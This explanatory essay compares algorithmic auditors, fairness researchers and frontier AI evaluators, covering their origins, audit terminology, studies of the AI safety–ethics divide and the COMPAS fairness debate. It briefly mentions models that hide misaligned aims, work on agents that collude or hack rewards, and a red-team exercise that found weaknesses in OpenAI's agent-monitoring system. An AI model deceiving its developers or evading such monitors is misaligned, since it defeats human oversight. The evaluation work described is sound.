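# How algorithmic auditors, fairness researchers and frontier AI evaluators came to test AI by different rules

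## Three groups that test AI systems

Three groups test AI systems to learn what harm they can do, and to tell others about it. These systems may be programs that rank job applicants, face-recognition services that police forces buy, or general-purpose models that write software and answer questions about chemistry. Algorithmic auditors try to hold the makers or users of automated systems to account by investigating systems already in use. They are journalists, academics, civil society groups and some commercial firms. Fairness researchers, who come from machine learning and the social sciences, define unequal treatment by automated systems, measure it and try to reduce it. Frontier evaluators test the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models, for severe risks such as help with building weapons or the loss of human control over a system. They work in non-profits,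 government institutes and the AI companies themselves.

All three groups use the terms "audit", "evaluation" and "third party", but they often mean different things by them. Much of the difference comes from where each group learned its trade.

### Where the groups came from

Algorithmic auditing grew out of a method for detecting discrimination by landlords and employers. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations in the United States worked with researchers to document the state of race relations. No statute yet protected civil rights, so these groups could rely only on persuasion, which they supported with figures on how often discrimination happened. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests across the country, which community groups helped to run.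 In a paired test, two people who match in every respect but race ask about the same home, and a difference in how the agent treats them counts as evidence. Social scientists later replaced most live testers with fictitious applications, which allow tighter control and a much larger scale. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback, as Mökander (2023) reports in *Auditing of AI*. An algorithm audit can apply the same idea to software by having a program pose as a user, change one detail at a time and record what comes back. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers on such audits to about 2013.

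Investigative reporters and campaigners brought the habit of collecting evidence that an institution has not offered and publishing it under their own name. The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, recruited a panel to install a custom browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face-recognition product on pictures of members of Congress, and the product wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the product's default. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits are most informative when they examine a system as people actually use it, and they note that police departments do not reliably follow the manual. Commercial firms also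 sell audits, including O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded.

Fairness research took shape as a field at a one-day workshop in Montreal in December 2014, part of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the workshop, known as FAT/ML. Their announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, discussed a 2014 White House report, which had warned that decisions based on large data sets could discriminate without anyone intending it. The organisers asked which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can stay accurate without discriminatory bias. They also asked an auditor's question, whether there are practical ways to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy.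 O'Neil, who spoke on the closing panel, recalled in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, a 2014 post on her blog, mathbabe, that when she left her job in 2011 to study these matters, nobody else seemed to be thinking about them.

The workshop ran for several years and grew into a separate conference, FAT*, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. A press release on the conference's website announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 participants. The two prize-winning papers were representative of the field. One calculated how much accuracy a classifier must lose to reach a given level of fairness. The other examined a tool that helps staff of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to follow up. Google and Facebook's research arm were among the funders, so from its first year the conference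 took money from companies whose products its participants might study. The conference was renamed ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting, and by 2025 it had grown to 217 peer-reviewed papers, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025). Many academic auditors also publish there, which is one reason outsiders often assume that auditors and fairness researchers are a single group.

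Frontier evaluation is the youngest of the three and grew out of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a small theory organisation run by the researcher Paul Christiano. In 2022 it hired Beth Barnes and set up a team, ARC Evals, to explore independent evaluation of the newest models, according to the organisation's own history, quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. The team became a separate non-profit in December 2023 under the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. In London, Apollo Research (2023) announced itself in May 2023 with a narrower concern, models that appear to share their developers' aims but hide that they do not. That same month, Toby Shevlane and colleagues made the general case for such testing in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. The UK government was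 also building a team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". On 2 November 2023 the taskforce became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

These organisations now have more money than few auditors could expect. Apollo Research asked for another $4–6 million when it started. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, receives £66 million a year and tests leading models before their release. Ten governments and blocs, among them the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, coordinate their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice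 Document* (2026) describes the network as a joint effort to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. Frontier evaluators publish less at conferences than fairness researchers do. Their findings appear mostly on their own websites and in the documents companies release with new models. METR's list of publications for autumn 2026 includes a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk report.

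### People and bodies that belong to more than one group

The three labels describe kinds of work, and one person can do more than one kind. Barocas helped found the main meeting place of fairness research and also co-wrote the history of auditing recounted above. O'Neil spoke at the first FAT/ML workshop and runs an auditing firm. The computer scientist Deborah Raji has published work at academic conferences on fairness and AI ethics about both companies' audits of themselves and audits by outsiders. Stephen Casper, who studies the safety of AI models, brought a frontier evaluator's concern to the fairness researchers' conference in 2024, with a paper on why auditors need more than the ability to query a system. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds open tools that outsiders can use to inspect language models.

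The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil rights and civil liberties organisation in Washington, covers hiring software and frontier models in the same publications. Miranda Bogen, who founded its AI Governance Lab, told an AI safety audience in May 2025 that she did not come from that field. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, gave the keynote at an October 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation, according to Princeton CITP. Many speakers at the workshop agreed that independent evaluators need legal protection and shared terminology.

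An institution can also take up another group's concerns and later drop them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for the new body's tests: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The second included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the government planned to build on the work of British bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that security had been its focus from the start. That is hard to accept without qualification, because the 2023 document lists effects on society as a separate priority.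 The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute among the critics of the change.

### The basic vocabulary

An evaluation is any systematic test of what a model or system does or can do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that different systems' results can be compared. An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard or claim, and others can act on the result, such as by imposing a fine if they are a regulator or declining to buy if they are a customer. Evaluations often supply the evidence for an audit. For example, a model's score on a chemistry benchmark becomes audit evidence when somebody compares it with a limit that the company promised to respect.

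Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which feed a system different inputs and assess the outputs, from process-oriented audits, which assess how a company manages quality and risk. He found that researchers working on the two kinds seldom talk to each other. The result of a process-oriented audit may not match how the product behaves, so a company with a biased product could pass.

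Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to draw out bad outputs or expose weaknesses. This term, too, covers at least two activities. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of assessment practices for CDT, Bogen (2025) points out that some people use red teaming to discover harms nobody had foreseen, and others use it to check whether a particular safeguard holds. Discovery requires a broad, varied group of testers who are free to explore, while checking a safeguard requires specialists who know which behaviour they are trying to provoke, and perhaps an agreed way of counting how often they succeed. If a law requires only "red teaming", the company can choose which kind to do.

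Assessments of AI systems can be classified by the assessor's relationship to the company. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a contract with the company. A third-party assessor, in the strict sense, has no contract with the company and is not under its control. Many people use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone the company doesn't employ, and much of the work they describe this way is second-party by the strict definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes how its member firms implement third-party assessments "where appropriate", so its use of the term covers outsiders whom the company brings in. Apollo Research likewise hoped in 2023 to serve as a "third-party external auditor" and said in the same announcement that it wanted to work with the companies.

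A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. White-box access lets a tester inspect a model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). Drawing on Casper's work, Bogen gives the example of a system that passes every statistical test for bias in its outputs but still reaches its conclusions through unacceptable stereotypes, which a black-box tester would have no way to detect.

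### What people mean by "audit"

Bogen's survey, published in January 2025, is the most useful map of these practices, because she sorts them by what they do and pays little attention to what they are called. She places each assessment on two scales. One is scope, meaning how narrow a question the assessor asks. The other is independence, meaning how much control the organisation under examination has over the exercise and over the way its results come out. Scope runs through four grades:

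| Scope | What the assessor looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm, including harms nobody has foreseen | Open-ended red teaming; interviews with communities a system may affect |
| Structured | Harms on a list drawn up in advance | Assessment against a government taxonomy of risks |
| Focused | One harm, studied by several methods | A study of a system's effect on elections |
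| Specific | One metric or one factual claim | The rate at which a hiring tool selects one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most |

Each grade has a typical weakness. Critics of exploratory work say it lacks rigour, for instance in sampling or experimental controls, and a company that explores its own product can avoid awkward topics. Specific tests produce numbers that people can compare and enforce, but they miss whatever the metric doesn't measure. They can also leave room for dispute over method. Bogen gives the example of Upstart, a lending company that an outside monitor was checking for fair treatment of borrowers. The two sides had narrowed the question to whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed, but they could not agree on the answer because they disagreed about how to handle statistical uncertainty.

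Bogen distinguishes low, moderate and high independence. She puts company teams in the low group, along with METR's work with AI developers, and notes METR's own warning that this work should not be mistaken for meaningful oversight. She rates the US AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as moderate, but with some hesitation because the parties had not disclosed the terms. The high group consists of journalists, academics and advocacy groups who investigate without the company's help and sometimes without its knowledge. They usually have the least access, since they can normally test only what the public can use.

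Audits in the middle grade vary widely. ORCAA audited the video-interview software of HireVue, a hiring-technology company, at HireVue's request. HireVue published the report but required readers to accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the way the findings were characterised. Academic researchers audited another hiring company, pymetrics. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered results. They made the contract and budget public, and the contract barred the company from editing the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest. A reader who knew only that both were audits of a company's claims about bias could not tell how far to trust either one.

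Bogen's scales have limits, some of which she acknowledges. They leave out whether an assessment happens before or after release, and whether it examines a model, a product in its setting or an organisation. Her placements can also become outdated. In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from another research group spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who works that closely with a company ranks low on her scale, but METR still reported unwelcome findings publicly.

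The word "audit" appears in nearly every part of this field. New York City requires an "audit" of automated hiring tools that centres on a specific measure of bias. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly "audits" of the largest online platforms, in which the auditor examines internal controls and gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, co-founded an institute to make third-party auditing of frontier AI universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he uses "auditing" to mean verifying developers' claims about safety and security and judging their practices against standards. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the institute proposes several levels of assurance, the lowest of which involves limited access and resembles the outside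 evaluations that AI companies use now.

Mökander offers a historical reason for the confusion. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. According to the sociologist Michael Power, its main product is comfort, because people with competing interests can deal with each other once a professional has looked at the books. Activist researchers ran audit studies of discrimination for the opposite purpose, to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. A company that commissions an audit usually hopes for reassurance, while a civil rights group that demands one usually wants to expose injustice.

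In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk to a safety audience, Bogen (2025) imagined people agreeing too quickly to support auditing, without noticing that they mean different things by it. A law is nearly finished when one side discovers that "you only meant frontier models, I actually meant classifiers". She most fears that the law will pass anyway and let companies tick a box without measuring what either side is concerned about.

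### The questions on which the groups differ

Agreeing on vocabulary would settle some of these disputes, but others would remain because the groups want to know different things. Their deepest disagreement is over harm. An auditor typically starts with people a system has already treated badly, such as applicants it rejected, while a frontier evaluator often looks for a harmful ability, hoping to find it before it hurts anyone.

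They also disagree about what a test result shows, and none of them can settle the question easily. One review covered more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, but only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the callback, although much discrimination happens after it. The British government warned in 2023 that its institute's evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a model can do and would not certify any system as "safe".

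The more access a tester has to a company's models, the harder it is to stay independent of the company. A journalist can test a public product without permission, but cannot test a model that its developer has not released. An evaluator whom the company admits can test unreleased models, sometimes working inside the company for weeks, but then has a relationship with the company to protect. How much access do testers need to reach a sound conclusion, and how much closeness to the company can they accept in return?

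The last dispute is over publication. Auditors who work without a company's permission decide for themselves what to publish. Testers who have signed an agreement may have to let the company delay a report or remove parts of it. Frontier evaluators have another reason to withhold details, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon could be dangerous.

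## How separate the groups are

Attempts to measure how separate these groups are mostly count who writes papers with whom or compare the papers' topics. They use two categories, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Fairness researchers and academic auditors both count as ethics, along with people who study privacy, copyright or misinformation. Frontier evaluators count as safety, but far more of the researchers in that category try to make models reliable or understand how they work internally.

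### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing. The others are the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "disparate impact". In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords alone gave false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They had a language model check whether each matching paper was about one of the two subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

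Which side a paper belonged to still depended on its keywords. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the remaining 609 counted as mixed. Some keywords are very general, such as "validation" for safety and "transparency" for ethics. Authors received a score from their papers in the same way. The network of authors included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

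In that network, 83.1% of co-author links stay within one side. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and for ethics authors the figure is 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller found more links within a side than in comparison networks where they shuffled the labels or rewired the links at random.

The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Just over half of the authors in the network have a mixed record. An author with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, so every link between the sides involves an author with a mixed record whom the count has placed on one side. A joint paper also counts towards both authors' scores and pushes them towards the same label, which raises the figure regardless of why they worked together. Linking papers that share an author avoids this problem, because each paper's label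 depends only on its own text. By that measure, the share of links within a side falls to 71.2%. Of the links that involve a safety paper, 46.5% connect it to another safety paper.

Few authors connect the two sides. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety authors to ethics authors, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58.0% of them and the top 5% in 88.1%. They therefore call the exchange between the fields fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still appeared in 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% in 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected people, the share of links within a side rose to 90.7%, which is a better sign that these authors hold the two sides together.

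The distances between the groups are also smaller than the paper's word "schism" suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% in the shuffled network. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a safety author in five steps than to reach another ethics author. Safety looks like a fairly close community, and ethics like a loose collection of smaller ones.

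### What the papers are about

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to see which risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on corrupted or unusual data. The smallest of the eight risk types, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers that discussed AI as a threat to human existence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that its public image is too narrow. Their search terms, which were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", help explain the result, because "robust" brings in papers by many engineers who may never have thought of themselves as part of a safety movement. They also left out forum posts and most preprints, where people worried about catastrophe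 do much of their writing, and their search ended in November 2023.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared AI ethics and AI safety directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). Their ethics set was all 1,770 papers that FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. Their safety set combined the 383 papers from the earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and about 35 organisations, including METR, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk or remedy.

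Some topics appeared almost entirely in one side's papers. Only ethics papers gave much attention to algorithmic management at work or to people who cannot appeal an automated decision, and only safety papers gave much to outsiders who maliciously tamper with an agent's reward signal or to agents that collude. Both sides wrote about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can interpret, though often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that someone can be held to account after a system fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

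The two sets of papers have become more alike in wording over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average for ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the cause may be AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound similar. They distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and recommend the last. Two researchers can work together on a faulty benchmark without agreeing about the long-term future or joining each other's institutions.

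Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, are more critical. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems that might escape control, be misaligned or serve malicious users. By this definition, safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, which explains part of the contrast.

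### What the counts leave out

The size of the gap depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Oduro compared 4,317 papers that both they and Roytburg and Miller had classified. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but on only 27% of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro's method put most of the others under general reliability or ordinary machine learning. No neutral definition settles the matter. The simplest would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including fairness research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

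The "ethics" category is just as loose. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 42% of ethics papers are about fairness and discrimination, and another 23% are about privacy. Sorting papers by venue also produces some odd results. Stephen Casper's 2024 paper on auditors' access counts as ethics because FAccT published it, even though it is written from a frontier evaluator's point of view.

People who test systems for a living hardly appear in these studies. Silva and Oduro found 11 safety papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 13 safety papers on auditing and third-party evaluation, and 67 papers on algorithmic and bias audits among 4,226 ethics papers. METR, newsrooms and civil rights groups seldom publish at conferences. We can therefore learn something from the studies about the academic fields around auditors and frontier evaluators, but very little about how often the two groups talk to each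 other. The studies don't measure the distance between auditors and fairness researchers, because they count both as "ethics".

### The quarrel of 2023

The disagreement became public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. The first work they cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the harms of large language models. The dispute over that paper had ended computer scientist Timnit Gebru's job at Google.

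On 31 March Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they accused its signatories of fearmongering about imagined digital minds while ignoring how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold the companies accountable.

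People on the other side thought the critics were neglecting the larger danger. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute behind the letter, said in a June 2023 interview that extinction was not a distant prospect and that other issues would cease to matter once it happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote both as evidence that safety advocates treat discrimination as minor, but both men were ranking dangers, and neither denied in these remarks that biased systems do harm. That November, at the UK's AI safety summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the ranking. She asked whether it was not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets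 her as asking whose safety was at issue.

In a commentary that OODA Loop reposted, Bender also objected to the word "schism" because it implies that the groups were once a single whole. The groups began separately, which supports her objection.

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly a factual claim, and the evidence is mixed. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics stayed at 5–7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025 while safety grew, and the yearly number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. Safety research did not crowd out ethics across these conferences as a whole, although by 2025 ethics had a smaller share than safety at the technical ones. Talk of extinction may still have drawn government attention away from present harms, since the British institute dropped its work on bias.

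### How outsiders describe the safety community, and how its members answer

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an epistemic community, whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They examine how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In their example, a student hears from people with the same concerns at every stage, from joining a reading group and getting career advice to working at an AI company and reading safety papers on the community's forums in the evening.

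This account explains how a set of ideas can spread without much outside criticism. But Ahmed and colleagues chose to leave the ethics community largely out of their study, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no equivalent study of that community, so it is hard to say which of these habits are unique to safety. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024 and traced the movement's intellectual roots to eugenics. That history, even if they are right about it, cannot show whether a particular model would help someone build a weapon.

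Safety researchers have practical reasons for working outside universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in slower fields. Universities also lack the computing power to train frontier models. But Krueger has also criticized the field. In 2023 he reported that colleagues avoided academic venues because everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is close to the critics' own complaint that the field is insular. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a major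 funder of AI safety, which makes its criticism of the field more notable.

Members of the community also defend their choice of subject by arguing that nobody can document an unprecedented catastrophe before it happens, so preventing one requires reasoning ahead of the evidence. Critics reply that such reasoning feeds hype and rests on poor predictions. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* takes a middle position and defends speculation that stays within what people can reasonably understand from present AI and the societies that will use it.

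### Why the gap exists

Separate institutions might explain the gap even if the groups' ideas didn't differ. People usually write with colleagues, and a METR researcher and a civil rights auditor rarely share an employer, a funder or a conference. Training might also explain it. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety mentors, gives its graduates contacts in AI safety before they have published much. Or people's concerns might explain it, since someone who expects AI to overpower humanity within a few years has little reason to spend a year auditing hiring software. A co-authorship network can't distinguish these explanations, because each would keep people in different groups from writing papers together.

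Roytburg and Miller infer from the large overlap in the fields' themes that the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual. The overlap doesn't establish this, because researchers can share a theme such as interpretability and still want different things from it, as the 2026 comparison found. Separate conferences can't fully explain the divide either, since two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample appeared at the same general conferences as nearly all the safety papers. Distinguishing the remaining causes would require following individual researchers over time to see whether they changed employer, mentor or opinion before they changed co-authors.

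## Harm as unequal treatment by systems in use

When auditors and fairness researchers speak of harm, they usually mean something that has happened or is happening to identifiable people. For example, Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged Brian Russell for unemployment benefit fraud. He filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts his case among more than 20,000 that the system falsely flagged.

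Harm of this kind often affects some groups more than others. The Gender Shades audit found that face-analysis software made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about other groups. Fairness researchers concentrate on these differences, while auditors would also object to a fraud detector that wrongly accused people in every group at the same rate.

### Lost opportunities and lost standing

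Both groups use the distinction between allocative and representational harm that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a social group of an opportunity or a resource, such as a job, a loan or a home. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides allocative harm into lost opportunities and lost money. Representational harm occurs when a system's output portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or leaves it out, and so affects how others regard its members. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites search engines that returned more men than women for "doctor", or pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

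One system can cause both kinds of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a program that too often classifies female computer scientists as teachers. These errors reinforce a stereotype about who has technical skill, and if universities recruit from the results, the women also lose a chance at a job.

Allocative harm is easier to count than representational harm, because someone can usually find out who got a loan, for example. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers. They linked 198 to allocative harm and 104 to representational harm. None of those 104 covered how users interact with a system's output, although representational harm lies largely in what people come to believe.

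In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research attribute part of the difficulty to loose definitions. Writers on AI sometimes use "harm" for what a system does and sometimes for its effect on the world. The researchers separate the two using speech act theory, a theory from the philosophy of language about what speakers do by saying something. They define the harm as the effect, which is the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy such as one of race or sexuality. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are kinds of behaviour that cause it. A system stereotypes when it treats a trait, even a flattering one, as the mark of a genuine member of a group. It demeans when it disparages a group as different without making the difference a test of membership. It erases when it denies a socially important difference, for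 instance by stating that bisexuality does not exist.

### COMPAS and its error rates

Much of the later research on fairness grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, compared the scores of named defendants with what happened afterwards. COMPAS had rated Brisha Borden high risk and Vernon Prater low risk. ProPublica reported that Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

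Two cases prove little about a tool, so the reporters also gathered data, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores from before trial and matched names and birth dates to court records. Anyone with a new arrest within two years counted as a reoffender, which followed the guide that the tool's developer, Northpointe, gave to its users. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters treated medium and high together as "higher risk". The results for Black and white defendants were:

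| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score.

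Northpointe rejected the analysis and pointed to the comparison in the bottom row. In both groups, about six in ten people labeled higher risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant much the same thing for each. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Three other researchers found that each score carried the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, a property called calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed on ProPublica's data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity, and that its error rates were unequal. Some critics had said that ProPublica set the threshold for "higher risk" too low, but she also found a large gap in error rates at the stricter threshold they preferred.

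Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe measured how many of the people it flagged went on to reoffend. A judge reading a score wants Northpointe's figure, because it shows how far to trust the label, but a defendant who intends to stay out of trouble has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

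Differences in criminal history explain some but not all of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. The data also have faults. ProPublica found wrong matches between scores and court records in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important problem in the two-year data sets, which many later fairness studies reuse.

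### What the arithmetic proves

Chouldechova showed that a single equation connects the two sides' figures. It holds for any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
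- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags anyway.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people reoffend and the tool flags 65% of them, or 390. Those 390 must make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 650 people and is wrong about 260 of them. The other 600 people did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 260/600, or about 0.43. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 360 people reoffend and the tool flags 234 of them. It flags 390 people in total, 156 of them wrongly. The other 840 people did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 156/840, or about 0.19. The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 for the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65 for the second.

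In this example, the tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, entirely because the groups reoffend at different rates.

If base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, it therefore cannot have both predictive parity and equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.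 Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

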